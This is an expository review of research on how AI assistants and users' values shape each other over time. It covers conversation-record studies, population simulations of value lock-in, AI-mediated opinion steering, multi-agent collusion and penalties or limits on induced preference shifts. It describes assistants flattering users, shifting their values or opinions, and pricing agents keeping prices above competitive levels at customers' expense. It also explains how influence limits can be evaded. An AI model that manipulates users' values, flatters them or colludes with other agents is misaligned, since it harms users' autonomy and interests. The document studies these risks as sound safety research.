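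*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of conversation records that covers values. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One category covered users who hand their moral judgements over to the assistant. In severe cases, users do this systematically, for example by telling the assistant that they trust only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 such conversations daily.

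The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that users later regretted or disowned in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that no such distortion occurs. The result probably reflects the method more than the users, because a single conversation seldom reveals what a person valued beforehand, and someone whose values have changed has no reason to come back and complain.

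Among conversations that users rated, the share with the potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of influence.

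Records that link a user's conversations over months would be much more informative than single conversations. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may point to a serious problem. Similarly, asking an assistant once whether it was wrong to miss a funeral is different from asking it for a moral verdict every week. But companies own most of these records, and linking them increases the privacy risks.

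Researchers could also estimate people's values from their conversations instead of using questionnaires. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted with a bot called Day about their everyday lives in at least eight sessions over about a month. The researchers then compared a language model's estimate of their values with their PVQ-RR answers to test what an agent can learn about values without asking about them directly. But Rahman and colleagues found that people pick up words from the model they are talking to, so an estimate based on a user's messages may partly reflect the agent's language. Comparing the estimate with a questionnaire given at the start would not rule this out, because the borrowed language could build up later.

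Simulated users are weak evidence about influence because the language model or the researchers' rules determine how they change. Mitchell and colleagues add that long simulations tend to become unrealistic and that simulated people can be stereotypes. Simulated users are still useful for checking a measuring method, since a researcher can make one care 10% less about security each month and see whether the method detects the change.

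A company could combine the strengths of trials and records by randomly varying one feature among its ordinary users, as Han and colleagues did at Meta when they changed the weight on heart reactions. It could invite some users from each group to fill in a questionnaire about their values at the start and again six months later. The conversations would be natural and the comparison fair, but only if users agreed to take part and the company let outsiders see the results.

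### An experiment with four arms

No study described here tracked both a person's values and an agent's estimate of them while the agent adapted to that person over months. Rahman and colleagues measured values repeatedly and had a control group, but the models had only one conversation with each person. One of Akbulut and colleagues' models adapted to its users from day to day, but for less than a week. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the models started every conversation with no memory of the last one.

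An experiment on co-adaptation would ideally have four arms, in which neither side can adapt, only the agent can, only the person can, or both can. The invented figures below, on the personal-focus scale, show why researchers would need to record both sides. The person starts at −0.4, but the agent initially treats them as if they were at +0.2.

| Who can adapt | Person ends at | Agent's estimate ends at | Remaining gap |
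|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Agent only | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person only | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last arm scores perfectly on the usual measure of alignment, which is how closely the agent's estimate matches the person's values. It is also the arm in which those values changed most. They moved 0.4 points toward the agent, which left the agent less to learn. This was twice as far as they moved with an agent that could not adapt, so the agent's adaptation accounts for half of the movement.

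In a real study, an agent that adapts might instead influence people less, because it moves towards their values and stops pressing its original assumptions. Researchers could find out by comparing the last two arms. They would also need a group with no agent, since people's values shift over several months anyway.

The two arms in which the person cannot adapt are the hardest to run. A simulated user can keep the same values forever, but then the experiment compares people with software. Researchers could instead give the agent a new participant with similar starting scores for each session, so that the agent keeps learning but no participant builds up exposure. The agent would learn about a type of person rather than an individual, though. Asking participants to stick to their original values would not work either, because they would be acting, and people don't always notice when their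 priorities have changed.

A more practical design would let everyone change and vary only the agent. One group would use an agent that never adapts, a second would use one that adapts to them, and a third would use one that adapts to somebody else. The third group's agent would change as much as the second's, but not in response to the person using it. If people's values shifted further in the second group than in the third, the cause would be the agent's responsiveness to them rather than the fact that it keeps changing. This design would measure the influence that matters most to users, but it would not show how the agent would have developed with a person who stayed the same.

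Even this design would need about 390 people in each group to detect an extra shift of 0.2 standard deviations. The full four-arm version would need about 780 in each arm to show that joint adaptation has an effect of that size beyond the two separate effects. It needs more people per arm because the calculation combines the errors of four averages, and the total comes to about 3,100. If only 39% stayed to the end, as in the OpenAI trial, the researchers would have to enrol more than 8,000. A good measurement at the start would reduce these numbers, since it accounts for much of the difference between people.

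A long trial also complicates consent, because a participant's wish to continue could be an effect of the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking participants to renew their consent as a study goes on. Someone other than the agent could also check participants for changes they said at the start they would not want.

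## What happens among many people and many agents

The four-arm experiment assumes that each agent affects only the participant who uses it. But someone whose views shift after six months with an assistant will talk to friends and colleagues, some of whom may be in the comparison group. If their views shift too, the trial will underestimate the agent's effect.

Tsoi and colleagues accept that alignment involves more than two parties, and write that all the actors must find and follow "a shared, implicit social contract". But their decision model contains only one agent and one person. It has no variable for what a housemate expects of the robot, or for a second robot in the same kitchen.

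### Everyone learns at once

A robot can learn to work with a person more easily when the person isn't also adapting to it. Suppose the two pass plates to each other along a counter and start 100 cm apart. After each attempt, the robot moves 90% of the way to where the person last stood. If the person stays put, the gap falls to 10 cm after one attempt. If the person follows the same rule, the two pass each other and end up 80 cm apart, then 64 cm after the next attempt. When each moves a fraction $k$ of the way, each attempt multiplies the gap by $|1-2k|$, so the gap closes in one attempt if each moves half the way. A robot tuned on people who stand still can therefore do badly with people who adapt. A similar problem arose in the table-carrying pilot by Nikolaidis and colleagues, when both partners kept switching strategies at the same time.

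Isa and colleagues proved that a helper and the person or AI agent it assists can still reach a good outcome when both are learning. But their proof covers only a single, fixed objective.

When several people share an agent, some will try to influence it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on people who misreport their preferences to influence a model. Suppose a household agent sets the heating to the average of what two people request. One wants 19 degrees and the other wants 23, so honest requests give 21. If the first asks for 15, the average falls to 19. The second can restore 21 by asking for 27, and neither has a reason to stop exaggerating. An agent that treats these requests as honest would conclude that the two people's preferences are rapidly diverging.

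A different rule can remove the incentive to exaggerate. If three people want 19, 21 and 23 degrees and the agent picks the middle request, the third gains nothing by asking for 30. That person could still gain by getting the one in the middle to like a warmer house, perhaps with the agent's help. Rules against misreporting usually take people's real preferences as given, so they don't prevent this kind of influence. Cai and colleagues likewise present separate formalisms for players who adapt to one another and for values that change.

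Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by starting with values that an institution has already settled. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, takes this approach. It sorts values into universal ones, those of a nation or industry, and those of an organisation, and explicitly leaves out those of individuals. That is workable for an agent that processes insurance claims, but co-adaptation is about the values of individuals.

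### A thousand people with personal assistants

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, has the most developed model of such a population. By default it simulates 1,000 people, each with an assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values $V$, another represents the assistant's model of them $M$, and a third represents the environment $E$, meaning the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step,

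$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w_{\text{learn}}(E_t-V_t)+w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_t-V_t)+\text{noise},$$

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t).$$

The person moves towards the assistant's picture of them, the environment and the average of their social contacts, $\bar V_t$. The assistant updates its picture at the learning rate $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust a well-aligned assistant more and so let it shape them more. But $\alpha$ measures how far the assistant pulls the person, so "influence strength" is a clearer name.

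Consider one person without social contacts, in an environment that moves $v=0.002$ per step in a constant direction. Eventually all three move at that speed. The assistant covers a fraction $\lambda$ of its distance from the person at each step, so with $\lambda=0.1$ that distance must be $0.002/0.1=0.02$. The person has to move 0.002 per step while the assistant pulls them back by $\alpha\times0.02$. Their lag behind the environment is therefore

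$$\frac{v(\alpha+\lambda)}{\lambda\,w_{\text{learn}}}.$$

With the default adaptability, $w_{\text{learn}}=0.05$, this gives:

| Influence strength $\alpha$ | Person's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

An auditor who compared the assistant's picture of a person's values with their actual values would find the same close match in all three rows, even though the person in the last row is six times as far behind as the person in the first. People using the assistant would not notice either. In the model, the probability that they use it depends only on the gap between the assistant's picture and their actual values, and with the default settings that probability is 99.8% in every row. This is a form of value lock-in, because the assistant holds people to past values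 while the two appear to agree.

These lags are larger because the environment keeps moving in one direction. By default, the environment in the simulations takes steps of the same size in random directions, which partly cancel out. The same equations then give a typical lag of about 0.006 without influence and 0.015 at an influence strength of 0.5, ignoring the noise in people's own values. The assistant still slows people's adaptation, but by much less. Serious lock-in requires conditions that keep changing in the same direction, or one large change.

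### Shocks and flattery

Tomašev and colleagues simulate large changes by moving the environment suddenly, then count the steps until average utility returns to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery takes longer when influence is stronger, and much longer when $\alpha$ is above 0.25 and $\lambda$ is below 0.1, because the assistant then pulls hard towards an outdated picture. In 150-step runs with an extreme shock at step 30, people recovered quickly when $\alpha$ was 0.1 but were still far from the new environment at the end when $\alpha$ was 0.5.

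The researchers describe the second group as trapped, which is too strong, because they also prove that the system always returns to equilibrium after a shock. With the default settings, the equations imply that about 6% of the shock would remain at the end of that run with weak influence and 37% with strong influence, and the remainder would keep shrinking. How much this matters depends on whether a step represents a day or a year, which the model doesn't specify.

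Flattery enters through a sycophancy index $s$, which makes the gap between person and assistant seem smaller than it is. The probability of use becomes

$$\exp\!\big(-5(1-s)\,\lVert V-M\rVert^2\big).$$

This hardly matters at a gap of 0.02, since people already use the assistant almost all the time, but it does matter when the assistant learns slowly. If $\lambda$ were 0.004, the gap would be 0.5 and people would use the assistant 29% of the time. With $s$ at 0.8, that would rise to 78%. People would then hand more of their decisions to an assistant with an outdated picture of them.

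In the basic model, however, the assistant's influence stays the same no matter how much people use it. Someone who stopped using it would still be influenced, so the model cannot show whether stopping would end that influence. The model also assumes that the assistant never gives people new information. Because $M$ follows $V$, the assistant can only slow their adaptation, and the paper's theorem that error rises with $\alpha$ largely follows from this assumption. An assistant that explained a new law or a change in the climate would raise $w_{\text{learn}}$ and could leave its user better adapted.

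In one extension, an assistant does the reverse and filters what people see to suit their old values. If half of what they learn about the environment comes through that filter, the lag at an influence strength of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

### How one person's change reaches others

In the model, social influence pulls people's values together, an effect Tomašev and colleagues call normative mode collapse. Suppose two groups live in stable conditions that favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Without contact, each group settles at its own best value. With social influence and individual learning both at 0.05, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows, both approach 0, which suits neither group.

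Personal assistants do not cause this collapse. In stable conditions each assistant catches up with its user, so $M$ equals $V$ and the assistant's pull has no effect on the result. Assistants do affect the result when their developer gives them all the same values. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the developer's values are at 0 and pull on each assistant as strongly as its user does, the two groups settle at +1/2 and −1/2, even if their members never meet. This second cause of sameness is more worrying for an AI company because it requires only that many people use the same product.

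The outcome also depends on who talks to whom. In a simulation with ten groups, people reconnected every ten steps to the ten others whose values were closest to their own, and the groups stayed distinct. If a network has a few very well-connected people and outdated assistants keep their values from changing, the rest of the network falls behind by more than the number of those people would suggest.

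Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, give better evidence for one channel of influence, because they measured the bias before simulating its spread. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and abortion and less favourable to atheism.

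Their model of the spread has people combine their original opinion, with weight $h$, and the edited opinions of those they follow. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn, friends influence each other equally, and each edit moves an opinion a fraction $p$ of the way towards the model's own neutral point. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the shift from editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

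$$\frac{1-h}{h+(1-h)p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the network nearly doubles the bias when people give their original opinions a weight of 0.3, multiplies it by 4.7 when the weight is 0.1, and reduces it when the weight is 0.6. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used Gemma 3, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This ratio can be high where the original bias was small. The simulated people also followed the researchers' equation, which tracks opinions on an issue rather than values.

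A platform can set the direction of such a bias with one sentence in the model's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the Grok model, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the writer's position more often when the post was pro-life. Most of the difference came from one guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

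*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI can also bring people with different views together. It notes that most earlier studies looked at how AI changes conversations between people already in contact, and left open how it changes who talks to whom afterwards. In the DeepMind model, more contact between groups would reduce polarisation, but it would also wear away local values that suit each group's circumstances.

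### Is there a right set of values to adapt to?

All the losses in the DeepMind model are distances from $E$, so they count as losses only if a best set of values exists and people are better off for holding it. Tomašev and colleagues treat utility as something like happiness or success in coordinating with others. That fits the case of a driver who keeps getting into arguments because he still thinks the road belongs to cars in a town where most people now cycle, but it fits moral dissent badly. A man who refused to duel when his peers expected it would count as maladapted, and an assistant that helped him keep refusing would count as harmful.

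The researchers acknowledge this, citing the erosion of human rights as a change that people should resist. They suggest that stronger ties to past values might then protect people. In their equations, however, the assistant only delays such a change. If society drifts steadily towards intolerance, the person with an influence strength of 0.5 stays 0.24, or 120 steps, behind, while the person without an assistant stays 20 steps behind. Both drift at the same speed, and the assistant doesn't give anyone a reason to reject the change.

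It is also hard to separate $E$ from what people already value. In one extension, institutions move towards the population's average values, which slows the environment. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, 0.05, the environment moves at half its outside speed with no influence from assistants, a third with $\alpha$ at 0.1, and a seventh with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the person's lag is only 0.034, compared with 0.24 when institutions don't respond, because there is less change to keep up with. The slowest society would therefore look well adapted by the model's measure of utility.

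These problems also affect the proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, which weakens the assistant's influence when the person is far from $E$ and restores it once they have caught up. It works in simulation, especially if the assistant also learns faster during the change. Outside a simulation, somebody has to estimate $E$. If a company used prevailing opinion as the estimate, its assistants would do less to reinforce people's existing values whenever that opinion changed.

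### When norms and values chase each other

Norms are easier to observe than an ideal set of values, and members of a group can argue about them. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) consider organisations whose members are people paired with agents that act for them. Such an organisation is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values support each other. It can move towards equilibrium by revising its norms. Members can contribute through value reflection, in which they reconsider their priorities or notice ones they had overlooked.

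The proposal lists several kinds of mismatch, with examples from a pandemic:

| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Getting vaccinated despite a religious objection |
| A person's action and a norm | Not wearing a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Opposing compulsory vaccination |
| A person's values and those of others | A lung patient whose colleagues don't wear masks |
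| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule that outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and what people do | A strict mask rule that most passengers ignore |

An organisation that tracked only compliance would miss the first case, because the person followed the rule. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that separate people who accept a norm from people who fear the penalty. To build these measures, researchers first need a way to compare norms, which organisations usually write as rules, with values, which must be inferred.

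They also expect two tipping points. At one, a shift in values forces the organisation to change its norms, for example because members no longer trust it to keep them safe. At the other, people have lived with a norm for so long that it changes what they value. Nobody yet knows how to predict either.

Timing matters because the environment, the norms and people's values change at different speeds. An invented case shows how well-meant revisions can fail. A software company sets how strictly people must review code written by AI agents, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each quarter it asks programmers how much they care about security compared with speed, on the same scale. After a strict quarter, little has gone wrong and everybody is tired of waiting, so they care less about security. After a lax quarter, faults have reached customers, so they care more. Suppose their answer is always 100 minus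 the previous quarter's strictness, so that a strictness of 70 leads to an answer of 30.

| Quarter | Rule, if it matches the last survey | Programmers | Rule, if it moves halfway | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 42.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 48.8 | 57.5 |

In the first version, the company does exactly what its programmers asked for each time, yet the rule is 20 points from their current view every quarter. After a year, everything is back where it started. If the company moves only halfway toward each request, the swings shrink by about 29% a quarter on average. A much slower response would avoid the swings but leave an outdated rule in force for longer.

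The programmers' assistants might answer the survey for them, using the programmers' priorities from the previous quarter. Then, even if the company moves only halfway, the swings shrink by about 13% a quarter instead of 29%. Frequent surveys won't fix this if the assistants keep giving old answers.

It is also doubtful that the programmers' values changed at all, since priorities that reverse within six months look more like reactions to the most recent annoyance. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that organisations may overfit their norms to temporary demands if members never reflect on what they want. In this case, reflection might mean asking programmers during a quiet quarter how strict the rule should be across good and bad quarters.

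Under the proposal, agents would start reflection when they repeatedly fail to find actions that satisfy both the norms and the person's values. One danger is that the system can reach equilibrium by persuading members to accept an unjust norm. The researchers say that some disobedience can be desirable and that near-equilibrium may be enough, but a measure of mismatch alone doesn't show whether the norms or the person's values should change.

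### Experiments on shared conventions

Experiments have begun to test how groups that include language models form conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs repeatedly described things to each other. Pairs of people developed shared descriptions, and so did pairs of models, but mixed pairs did not. Prompting the models to write messages about as long as people's did not solve the problem, even though participants then couldn't reliably tell that their partner was an AI.

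Larger groups behave differently from pairs. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in a similar game and found that their effect on consensus did not simply increase with their number. People at first avoided expressions they thought came from an AI. As the agents' expressions moved closer to the group's usual ones, pressure to conform increasingly overcame this resistance. A pair has no majority to conform to, which may be one reason mixed pairs failed. Both experiments concern what to call things, and people may change their words much more easily than their values.

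Groups made up only of agents can be studied at a much larger scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that committed minorities of agents can overturn an established convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which twelve agents decide how much to give one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o. The choice of model could therefore affect which norms develop, though both models are now old. According to the same paper, the results also largely follow from the rules of the game, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

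### Agents that adapt to other agents

An agent that negotiates for someone has to work with other agents, which can lead it away from what that person wants. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical aid after an earthquake. One agent acts for a charity that wants to help those in greatest need, two act for governments that put their own citizens first, and one acts for a logistics company that wants to limit costs. All four share the goal of delivering aid. They could agree quickly on a plan and deliver the aid on time, yet neglect the people the charity most wanted to reach.

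Carichon and colleagues draw on studies of human groups to describe several ways this might happen. Members tend to believe whoever seems most confident or powerful, and check that person's claims less. A wish for agreement can lead a group to adopt one member's values and neglect the others'. Shared responsibility also makes it harder to find out who made a bad decision. Training agents to cooperate could strengthen these tendencies, because an agent that keeps raising its user's objection slows the group down.

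Competition doesn't necessarily protect users. Carichon and colleagues cite an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense. This is direct evidence about AI agents, but most of the other evidence Carichon and colleagues cite comes from people. They also leave open whether the harm would arise mainly from agents' dealings with each other or with users.

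The DeepMind model can quantify how strongly agents pull on each other's values. Suppose two people hold fixed values of +1 and −1, and their assistants learn from each other's output. If each assistant learns from the other at the same rate as from its user, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If they learn from each other five times as fast as from their users, they settle at about +0.09 and −0.09, so both represent their users as almost neutral. Once the assistants also influence their users, the two people's values start to converge, even if they never communicate.

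### Measuring misalignment across a population

Researchers who want to track such effects need a measure that covers more than one person and one agent. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population, human or artificial, have conflicting goals in a given area. If any two different goals conflict completely, it is

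$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'}2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n_g$ members hold goal $g$ and $n$ is the size of the population. A fuller version allows for partial conflict and for how much each side cares.

The researchers apply their misalignment score to a shop, a customer and the shop's recommender system. For groceries, all three want roughly compatible things, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases while the recommender tries to maximise the bill, and the score is 0.42. The average is 0.26. The researchers chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so the scores illustrate the method and do not measure a real shop. A single verdict of aligned or misaligned would be too crude here, because the same recommender serves the customer well for groceries and badly for household goods.

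The score can be misleading for large populations. Kierans and colleagues say that adding agents of any type is easy, but if 1,000 identical customers use the same shop and recommender, the score for household goods falls from 0.42 to about 0.002. Each customer is in the same position as before, but almost every random pair now consists of two customers, who have no conflict with each other. Counting only pairs that deal with each other would help, because every customer deals with the recommender and few deal with other customers.

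The score also falls when agents change people's goals. A population of 100 split evenly between two opposing goals scores 0.51. If the agents win over most of one side, so that 90 people hold one goal and 10 the other, the score drops to 0.18. It reaches 0 when everyone agrees, whether through discussion, manipulation or the use of assistants with the same built-in values. Researchers could partly correct for this by reporting how much each person's goals have changed since the start, alongside the remaining conflict.

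## Safeguards within the system's architecture

Measuring how far people's goals have shifted protects them only if the system responds to the measurement. Designers can reduce an agent's reward when it shifts people's goals, forbid it to shift them past a limit, have a separate program check the agent, or set rules that the people affected can enforce. Researchers have built few of these safeguards and have tested them mainly on simulated people.

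### Penalties in the objective

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives remove the agent's reward for changing a person, while a penalty reduces its reward when the person changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed such a penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), two years before Micah Carroll's work on DR-MDPs.

Their method first forecasts, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. A list of numbers $u_t$ describes a user's preferences at time $t$, another list $x_t$ describes the item they choose, and the item is worth $x_t^\top u_t$ to them. Nobody can observe $u_t$, so the researchers use records of what past recommenders offered and what users chose to train a neural network. It learns to predict each user's next preferences in a way that makes their actual next choice likely. To test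 a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user. They then sample a choice, add it to the user's history and repeat the process.

The penalty compares this forecast with a course of change that the designers trust:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under the recommender $\pi$. Designers can set $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ to the preferences the user started with, or to those the user would have developed if shown random items. Suppose a user's taste for political videos has reached 0.9, but would have been 0.3 with random items. Each political video then adds 0.6 to $D$.

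In simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' metric, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The simulated users followed a rule from earlier research, and the network forecast their preferences almost as well as if it had been given the rule. Real users' preferences may be harder to forecast, especially when a new recommender shows them things that no earlier one did.

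If a designer subtracts the penalty $D$ from engagement at full weight, the terms in $u_t^{\pi}$ cancel and leave $\sum_t x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}$. With the random-items baseline, this sum is the natural-shifts reward from the comparison of eight objectives. That reward protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also push Derek into poetry.

$D$ can also miss large changes. If a user's taste for political videos has tripled, that adds nothing to $D$ on a day when the system shows only football. Items the user has come to enjoy less than they otherwise would have make $D$ smaller, and can cancel out a shift in their taste for other items. An auditor could catch both cases by measuring the distance between $u_t^{\pi}$ and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ directly.

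A more basic objection to the baseline is that random items also influence users, and in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation they too caused some drift. Carroll and colleagues concede that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless recommenders. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some users welcome changes to their preferences. If someone joins a music service to learn to like jazz, the penalty treats their success as harm. The paper concludes that designers must learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences change. A question at sign-up could identify a goal such as learning to like jazz, but it would miss changes that neither the user nor the company foresaw.

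### Limits on how far a person moves

An agent that is penalized for influencing people can still do so whenever the gain in engagement exceeds the penalty. A limit on influence prevents this, however large the gain. Tsoi and colleagues propose limiting how fast an agent may change a person's trust and adding a term to the agent's objective to preserve the person's autonomy, but they don't specify either one.

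A limit on how fast an AI agent can shift a person's views still allows large shifts over time. A robot limited to five percentage points a week could raise its owner's estimate of its success rate from 60% to 100% in eight weeks, even if the true rate is 90%. Preventing this overshoot requires a separate limit, which designers can't set for values.

The autonomy term could use a measure called empowerment, which Kanwal and Tran describe as how much control a person has over what happens next. Researchers often define it by how much information a person's actions carry about the outcome. Someone with four buttons that have four different results has up to 2 bits of empowerment, and someone whose buttons all do the same thing has none. If an agent persuades the first person never to press three of the buttons, that person's empowerment doesn't change, because all four options are still available.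 Kanwal and Tran therefore say a measure of external options isn't enough when the agent can also change the person's beliefs and preferences.

Their own limit, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta(t)\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\leq B.$$

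The function $d$ measures distance, $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit per step and $B$ is the influence budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the distance from the baseline at time $t$, not the change since the previous step. With $\delta_{\max}=0.3$, an agent could move someone the full 0.3 in one step, or even from 0.3 below the baseline to 0.3 above it. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

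The three kinds of limit are easier to compare in a case where an agent moves someone 0.01 further from the baseline every week:

| Limit | What happens to the slow drift | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: the gap grows by at most 0.01 a week | Allowed, and reaches 0.52 in a year | Any change that is slow enough |
| Size: the gap never exceeds 0.3 | Stops growing after 30 weeks | A sudden change of 0.3 |
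| Cumulative: the weekly gaps add up to at most 3 | Uses up the budget after 24 weeks, at a gap of 0.24 | A large change that soon fades |

The cumulative limit is the strictest over a long period. Once the drift has used up the budget, the person has to be back on the baseline every week from then on, so even a good change can't last. A limit on size works better against slow drift, provided the designers don't keep moving the baseline to the person's current position.

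A fixed baseline has its own problem, because people also change without the agent. Suppose someone's position wanders by about 0.05 a month in random directions. After three years it will typically be about 0.3 from where it started, if the size limit allows, and nobody could tell from this person alone whether the agent was responsible. A company can, however, estimate the agent's average effect by comparing two randomised groups. With 1,000 people in each, the company would usually detect an average shift of an eighth of a standard deviation.

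However, the formula compares expected preferences, so it can miss influence that averages out. If an agent is equally likely to move someone 0.5 up or 0.5 down, $\Delta$ is 0. A system that drove half its users to one extreme and half to the other would pass the test for the population as a whole. Comparing the spread of the two groups as well as their averages would reveal this.

### Five agents and one person

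Even limits that work for each agent can fail when a person uses several. Take the personal-focus scale from Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Someone starts at −0.4 and uses a coding assistant, a shopping assistant, a news feed, a fitness coach and a companion app. Each may move the person by at most 0.3. If all five push towards personal focus and their effects add up, the person ends at

$$-0.4+5\times0.3=1.1.$$

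The person has moved by 1.5, from putting social values first to putting personal ones first, even though every agent stayed within its limit. If two of the five agents had pushed the other way, the net shift would have been only 0.3. But agents may well push in the same direction, since all three chatbots in that experiment briefly raised personal focus, each by slightly more than this limit allows.

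Dividing the budget gives each agent 0.06. That is probably too little for the fitness coach to be useful, and the share shrinks whenever the person installs another app. The alternative is one account for all five agents, with a total limit of 0.3. Whoever kept this account would need to know where the person is now, where they would have been without any of the agents, and how much each agent contributed.

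The last of these is the hardest. Suppose the coach and the companion would each move the person by 0.1 alone, but together they move the person by 0.4. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each agent adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Each adds 0.1 if first and 0.3 if second, so each is responsible for 0.2. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes tools that use the same method to measure how much each of a group's norms promotes a value. For five agents, the account keeper would have to estimate the person's position under all 32 combinations of agents, only one of which has happened.

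None of the obvious account keepers is ideal. If one of the five companies kept the account, it would have an interest in blaming the others. A public agency would end up with a record of what millions of citizens value. The person's own device seems the best choice, since it could give them a short questionnaire now and then and store the answers locally. The companies would still have to report to the device and follow its instructions, and they have little reason to do so without a law or a common standard.

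The device could also do without the 32 combinations and estimate only the total shift. When the total passes the limit, it could notify the person and have all five agents reduce their personalisation, although this is unfair to any agent that did not contribute to the shift.

### Budgets for both partners

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, limit how far both the AI and the human may change. Their system, BiCA, measures change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of choice probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If $\pi_0^H$ is the human's original policy and $\pi^H$ is the current one, training adds the penalty

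$$\lambda_H\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^H\,\|\,\pi_0^H)-\tau_H\big]_+ ,$$

where $\tau_H$ is the budget and the brackets count only the excess over it. The AI has a matching penalty. The weight $\lambda_H$ rises while the human is over budget and falls while they are under it, so the penalty comes to act much like a limit.

Measuring from a fixed starting policy matters here. Someone who used to accept half of an agent's suggestions and now accepts 90% has moved by a KL divergence of 0.37. If the designers reset the starting policy after each increase of ten percentage points, a budget of 0.04 would allow the whole change, because none of the four steps would exceed it.

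In Li and Song's main test, the AI had to cross an 8-by-8 grid while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around it. Its partner saw the whole map and sent short coded messages. Teams using BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of runs, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted.

The "human" was a neural network, so that gain doesn't show that mutual adaptation helps people. It also doesn't isolate the effect of mutual adaptation between networks, because the baseline lacked three other parts of BiCA: the learned message code, the component that translates between the two partners' internal representations, and the instructor that gives guidance. Any of these could account for the difference.

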